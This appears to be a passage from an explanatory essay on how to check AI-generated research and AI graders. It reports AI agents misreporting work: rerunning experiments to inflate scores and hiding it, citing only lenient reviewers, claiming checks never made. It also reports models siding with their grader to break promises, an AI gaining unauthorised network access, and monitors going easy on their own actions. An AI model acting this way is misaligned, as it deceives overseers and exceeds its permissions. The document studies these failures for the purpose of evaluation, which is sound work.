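The gain is still uncertain because the model's 240 choices included only 93 different claims. The 90% interval for the gain is 1.30 to 2.25 if only the runs vary, but 0.38 to 3.30 if the claims vary too. When Yang and Shi measured surprise against Sonnet's own expectations instead of the panel's, the gain was no longer statistically significant with both runs and claims varying. Removing the ten claims that contributed most eliminated nearly all of the gain over the original single-request runs.

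Of the 1.77-point gain, 1.04 points came from true claims and 0.73 from proposing fewer false claims that the panel expected to be true. Most of the avoided claims were near misses, including one that fell short of the required effect by 0.07 percentage points on one dataset.

How the model chose is also unclear. In a separate test, Sonnet rated 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had dropped, so it was probably not following the instruction literally. The researchers confirmed the result with one model on one benchmark. The rule helped on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench when they applied it to claims from GPT-6 Astra.

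A model can therefore sometimes improve its output by choosing among its own claims. But the optimiser that produced the selection rule had received scores based on the true answers in the tables. Most scientific fields have no such tables, and the harness tuned to a model's ratings shows what can happen without them.

### What acceptance by a reviewer is worth

Developers also use peer review to test AI-written papers. The AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers that entered blind review at a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. If a workshop accepted 20% of bad papers, a developer who submitted three bad papers would have a 49% chance of getting at least one accepted. A reader therefore needs to know how many papers the system wrote and how many of them the developer submitted.

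Review decisions are also noisy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

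Kirgis and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which they gave agents the research questions of two papers that were not yet public and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for the model and more for experiments.

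The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few signals from inside a model, found nothing useful, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Confidence inflation can therefore affect negative claims as well as positive ones.

The agents' internal reviewer was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but the experiments needed to change. In their final reports, both agents selectively cited the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools available to them, which had recommended accepting early drafts, even though the other reviewers were much more negative.

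The study does not show that the internal reviewer was reliable, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about both papers, and there was no good agent-written paper to test it on. The human graders may have been too harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way.

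Automated reviewers can also be lenient. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated them favourable or borderline for a workshop, but below the standard for a main conference. Nobody had compared these reviewers' verdicts with human decisions, so the share of bad papers they would accept is unknown.

### Write-ups that leave out the search

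A report that omits part of the work can mislead even a careful reviewer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

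GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models raised their reported scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good. In its log, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

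The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human invention in its training data and scored higher by partly rebuilding it, but its write-up omitted this. Testing on a held-out set would reveal the effect of the reruns, but not whether an idea was borrowed. Detecting a borrowed idea requires searching earlier work and checking the log.

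Gunsilius and colleagues' agents had also been searching for a result to present, and they reported effects in data that contained none. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented experiments, and saw the agents abandon attractive claims when the evidence went against those claims. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's agents had a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy reviewers who could object to weak evidence.

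Agents may also report checks that they never made. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those runs it did not tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such misleading reports as in runs where they covered every file. An agent's statement that it has checked all its data or references is therefore weak evidence unless the log shows those checks.

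Outsiders often lack the material to check an agent's claims. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code. Only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and the same share had a description of how results were checked for novelty.

Claims based on physical experiments also need an audit. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how it had identified its products. Experiments provide new evidence, but a system that misinterprets its measurements can report a failed synthesis as a success.

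### Why a proof checker is different

Mathematics has a much better way to check claims. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however many failed attempts came before it. The proof needs no correction for multiple testing because it could not have been accepted by chance.

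Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and solves 300 of them. A judge that accepts every correct proof and 2% of wrong ones would accept 74 wrong proofs, about a fifth of all the proofs it accepts. If the model made ten attempts at each unsolved problem, and the judge's mistakes were independent, the judge would accept at least one wrong proof for nearly 680 problems. A sound proof checker would accept no wrong proofs in either case.

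A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. A problem about positive whole numbers can become trivial if the formal version also allows zero. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. The proof is then correct, but it proves something other than the intended theorem.

When a system searches many problems, faulty formal statements become more common among its successes. Suppose 2% of 4,000 formal statements are accidentally easy because of such faults. A model that proves all 80 of those and 8% of the rest will have 394 proofs, about one in five of them of a faulty statement. The winner's curse then affects the wording of the problem rather than the proof. The risk is greater if the proposer also writes the formal statements. A reader should check the statement and the definitions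 it uses, and have Lean list the axioms behind the proof, which also reveals any unfinished steps.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 math papers generated by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The papers contained solutions or progress on 372 of them. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026).

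For those papers, the other 3,600 or so problems don't affect whether the formal theorems are true. They do matter for the remaining papers, about 400, because a problem can be counted as a success when its proof is convincing but flawed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers in less than a day because of errors. That is 0.4% of the total, but it includes only the errors found on the first day.

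The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much an exact checker can verify. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could check a proof that long by reading it, but the hypothesis, that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, takes only a few lines to state once Lean has a definition of the function. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks. The problem dates from 1859, so the search is also unlikely to have picked it because it was badly worded.

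A proof checker cannot tell whether a theorem is new or important. Those claims need the same outside review as any other paper.

### Programs that a search can exploit

Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence that a computer program is correct than passing a proof checker, even though both checks are automated. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a program can pass and still be wrong. A search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scorer will favour any that exploit gaps in the tests. The benchmark may also contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, which estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

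Scores that measure speed or accuracy are also noisy, as Epoch AI's agents showed by repeating their training runs. For these tasks, someone should rerun the winning program several times on inputs that the search never used, and compare its average score with that of the previous best program.

An expert can also examine the winning solution. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how TTT-Discover, an AI system, searched for a faster version of a GPU program used in the protein-prediction model AlphaFold. The version it found was more than 15% better than the best human one. The engineers who had set the task examined it and called it "legit". They found that it used much the same strategy as the best human programs but carried it out better. This gave them an explanation for the higher score that did not depend on the benchmark.

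## Using one model to grade another

People can often tell whether a chatbot's reply is honest or an agent's action is harmful, but they can't read millions of outputs, and no proof checker can make these judgments. Developers therefore have language models do most of the grading. These graders score models in safety evaluations, monitor agents as they work and supply the rewards in training. The graded model is the proposer and the grader is the judge. A grader's mistakes do the most damage when the developer also uses its scores to choose which outputs, or which version of the model, to keep.

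### Selecting against a grader

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes $n$ replies and the system keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Suppose the true quality of ordinary replies is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the grader's scores for them match their true quality exactly. Suppose also that one reply in a thousand has a flaw that causes the grader to score it 10, although its true quality is −3.

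| Replies sampled | Chance that the winner has the flaw | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |

Sampling more replies helps at first. With a thousand samples, the top-scoring reply is on average worse than one picked at random, even though its score is higher than with fewer samples. The grader judges 99.9% of replies correctly in every row, so a test on randomly chosen replies would find almost nothing wrong with it.

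Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a grader trained on human comparisons to predict which replies people prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so one large reward model stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then selected or trained for replies that the smaller ones scored highly. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed

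$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected replies and the model's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the damage from selecting too hard, so quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which makes $d$ about 1.4 for sixteen replies and 2.4 for a thousand.

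Later work tried averaging several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that averaging reduced the problem but did not remove it, because all the models shared some errors. In a recent case of the same decline, Yang and Shi tuned a harness to a model judge, and the judge's ratings rose as the share of true claims fell.

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times and changes the model to produce more of what the grader scores highly. It can still bring real improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods that raised a model's scores on safety benchmarks for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also improved results on a benchmark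 the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks make it unlikely that the gains came from luck or from tricks that work only on the original benchmarks. They are weaker evidence against shared error, because such benchmarks and audits often also use a language model to score answers.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

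If people label some of the outputs, a developer can estimate how often the grader is wrong and correct its pass rate. Let $\pi$ be the true share of right outputs, $t$ the share of right outputs that the grader accepts, and $f$ its false acceptance rate. The observed pass rate $q$ is made up of right outputs that pass and wrong ones that pass:

$$q=t\pi+f(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

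If a grader accepts 95% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones, and 92% of all outputs pass, then the share of outputs that are correct is $(0.92 - 0.40)/(0.95 - 0.40)$, or 94.5%. This is higher than the pass rate because the grader rejects more correct outputs (4.7% of the total) than it accepts incorrect ones (2.2%).

Now suppose the developer trains the model against this grader, and the remaining mistakes are ones the grader tends to miss, raising its false acceptance rate to 80%. The same 92% pass rate now means that $0.12/0.15$, or 80%, of outputs are right. A developer who still used the old error rates would report that 94.5% are right.

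Training can also raise the pass rate without improving the model. If 70% of outputs are right before and after training, but the grader's false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 80%, the pass rate rises from 78.5% to 90.5%. Correcting the new pass rate with the old error rates would give an estimated accuracy of 92%.

People therefore have to label outputs after the selection, from the system the developer intends to use. If the system shows users only the outputs that pass, the figure that matters to them is the share of those outputs that are right. That share is 98% in the first example and 83% after training, and people can measure it directly by labelling a random sample of passing outputs.

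The error rates also apply to only one version of the grader. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes graders whose prompts included example verdicts. When most of the examples were acceptances, the grader's acceptance rate rose to 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, the rate stayed close to the consensus, though this result comes from only two sets of examples. Rewording a grader's prompt therefore requires new labels, even if the graded model has not changed.

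A grader's error rates can also differ between kinds of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the grader's true and false acceptance rates in the estimate, and has a version that lets these rates vary between groups of outputs. That version helps when a grader is reliable on short factual replies, for example, but not on long ones.

### How certain the corrected rate is

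The error rates are themselves estimates, and a confidence interval has to include their uncertainty. If the three estimates are independent, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$SE(\pi)=\frac{1}{t-f}\sqrt{SE(q)^2+\pi^2SE(t)^2+(1-\pi)^2SE(f)^2}$$

Because the formula divides by $t-f$, its estimate is imprecise when the grader is poor. Suppose the grader has graded 10,000 outputs from the trained model above, and people label 500 more at random, finding 400 right and 100 wrong. The formula's estimate has a standard error of 8.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 64 to 96%. Ignoring the grader and reporting that 400 of the 500 labelled outputs were right would give a standard error of only 1.8 points. The formula does much worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores the share of labelled outputs that were right.

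Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the grader's pass rate on all outputs and subtracts the grader's average overestimate on the labelled ones. If 92% of outputs pass, and the grader's pass rate on the labelled sample is 12 points higher than people's, the estimate is 80%. A later version weights the grader's verdicts by how well they predict the human labels, so a useless grader gets a weight near zero. The table shows the standard errors for this example and for a better grader that accepts only 10% of wrong outputs.

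| Method | Grader accepts 80% of wrong outputs | Grader accepts 10% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Error-rate formula | 8.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

The better grader's 10,000 verdicts are as useful as about 900 extra human labels, while the same number from the grader that the model has trained against are as useful as about 25.

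Both versions of prediction-powered inference require a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. The error-rate formula doesn't need one, so it suits a developer who has deliberately labelled many rare failures. However, it works only if the grader has the same error rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones.

### When graders agree with each other

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use agreement among several graders instead. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that models can agree only because they share a bias, a memorised rule of thumb or a preference for answers in a certain position. The correlated errors described earlier make such agreement likely.

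*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared the scores that five models and three people gave to 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Two of the three criteria were matters of judgment, while the third, task quality, covered requirements that a rater could verify. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
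|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was 58% and 66% as strong. On task quality, their agreement with people was 88% as strong. Averaging scores from more models moved the result towards what the models had in common, not towards the human scores. On a separate set of medical questions, training models on human ratings made them use more of the scale but hardly changed how well their scores lined up with human ones.

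Any rater looks better when compared with the average of several people's scores than with one person's scores, because the average is less noisy. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared each model with the average of the three people, the correlation on task quality would have been 0.52, which would have appeared better than human.

People agreed only modestly with each other about what language is acceptable, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. But a developer can't use the models' consensus to find out what people would think.

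No analysis of the graders' scores alone can solve this problem. Suppose grader $j$ gives output $i$ the score

$$s_{ij}=\theta_i+c_i+e_{ij}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the output's true value, $c_i$ is an error common to all graders, and $e_{ij}$ is grader $j$'s own error. If the true value were $\theta_i+c_i$ and there were no common error, every score would be exactly the same. More graders give a better estimate of the sum $\theta_i+c_i$, but not of its parts.

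For example, suppose three graders all accept the same 90 of 100 outputs. All 90 may be right, or 20 may contain a mistake that none of the graders recognises. The scores are the same either way. If 20 do contain a mistake, a person who checks twelve of the accepted outputs at random has at least a 95% chance of finding one of them.

Statistical methods can at least make the ambiguity visible. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) recalculated rankings under different prior assumptions about the graders' errors. Rankings based only on model graders held up on many datasets but not all. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, keeps both explanations of the graders' agreement open as more judgments come in.

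Panels can help if their graders err in the same, known direction. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a panel of 14 graders that were too willing to accept outputs. Majority voting reduced the largest error in the estimated rates only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four graders objected cut it to 2.8%. A correction based on human labels for outputs from five models cut it to 1.2%, but the labelling took about 200 hours. The four-objection rule works because these graders were lenient, and it would make a panel of harsh graders less accurate.

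A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's comparisons, the median verdict of three language models was never more accurate than the best single judge, and was up to 12.8 points less accurate. The winner's curse exaggerates this gap, because Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best judge using the same verdicts they used to measure the gap.

### Monitors that watch their own model

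A monitor reads an agent's actions and flags those that look dangerous or wrong. Developers sometimes use the same model as both the agent and the monitor, and it may judge its own actions more leniently.

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar and colleagues tested AI monitors on four sets of coding and tool-use actions. The monitors missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the action appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling a monitor that it had produced the action did not have this effect. The finding fits Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, in which a model became more confident in an answer when it could see that it had given it.

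Labels alone made a difference in Chae and colleagues' experiment with story elements, but judging story elements is largely a matter of taste, and a label may have less influence when a monitor has a definite danger to look for. Giving the monitor a fresh conversation without the author's name protects against the effects of both the label and the earlier conversation. It doesn't help with dangers that the model fails to recognise in anyone's actions, and detecting those requires the proposer-by-judge test.

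Leniency toward its own work can also make a monitor look better in testing than in use. If a developer tests the monitor only on a fixed collection of other models' actions, in fresh conversations, and then has it review its own work in the conversation where it produced that work, the measured false acceptance rate will be lower than the actual rate in use.

Serious failures are usually rare, so a random sample for human labelling may contain none. Anthropic faced this problem when looking for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside computers during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an agent-based search of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the omission while collecting material for an outside evaluator,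 and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Detecting all four incidents is reassuring, but four is too few to give a good estimate of the miss rate. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. The staff who designed the scan also already knew about these incidents. To show with 95% confidence that a scan misses fewer than 5% of incidents, a developer would need it to catch 59 out of 59. Since real incidents are rare, most of the 59 would have to be realistic examples that someone planted among the transcripts without telling the scan's designers.

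### Models that learn to side with their grader

Even accurate labels describe only how a model behaves in the situations they come from. A model that has learned to seek its grader's approval may behave differently when it thinks the grader wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this pursuit of approval reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers want.

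To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and the developer's leadership prefers another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and compared their behaviour.

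If each copy uses the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is favouring the grader's preferences. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. In a check with three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership, the method identified the right target for all three on short programming tasks. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader's preferences slightly.

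Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional law. This increase was pronounced on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. When the documents put two of those other authorities in conflict, the results changed much less during training.

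The change also affected honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the work only by using it.

| Snapshot | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar change. The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who evaluated the model while it held that belief would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

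Højmark and colleagues looked into several other explanations, including that later snapshots had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. It is less clear whether the finding extends to released models, because these snapshots lacked the safety training that released models receive. The effect of training models to cheat on tests also varied widely. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

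Developers should label some outputs from ordinary use as well as from graded tests, because the model's outputs are less likely to be tailored to a grader in ordinary use.

### A developer assesses its own model

A developer that assesses the risk from its own model also trains the model, chooses the evaluations, decides when the results are good enough and picks the evidence to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. Its argument depends partly on the company's own alignment tests, and it lists as a limitation that models may recognise when they are being evaluated more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it has the weaknesses of self-verification.

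METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

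The developer and the reviewer therefore reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and the difference matters for the next model. If the risk is low because a model can't do much harm, the conclusion no longer holds when capabilities improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In other words, the assessment as a whole might have a high false acceptance rate. As an illustration, suppose an assessment concludes "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. That conclusion would multiply the odds that the risk is low by less than 1.2, so it should barely change a reader's belief.

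The review was more independent than Anthropic's own assessment, but not fully independent. It was fairly brief and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact it or veto its publication. METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change before publication. That resolves the concern about Anthropic's influence for this review, but a right of veto can still bias the public record, because readers never see the reviews that a developer blocks.

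METR had much more access than in October for two November reports on AI models speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. As a result, readers have to rely more on METR's judgment than they did in October.

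In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra writes that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If reviewers publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the reviewers too, and a developer gains less from choosing a friendly reviewer. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent full disclosure. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI, for example, it described its methods but left out the prompts it had used.
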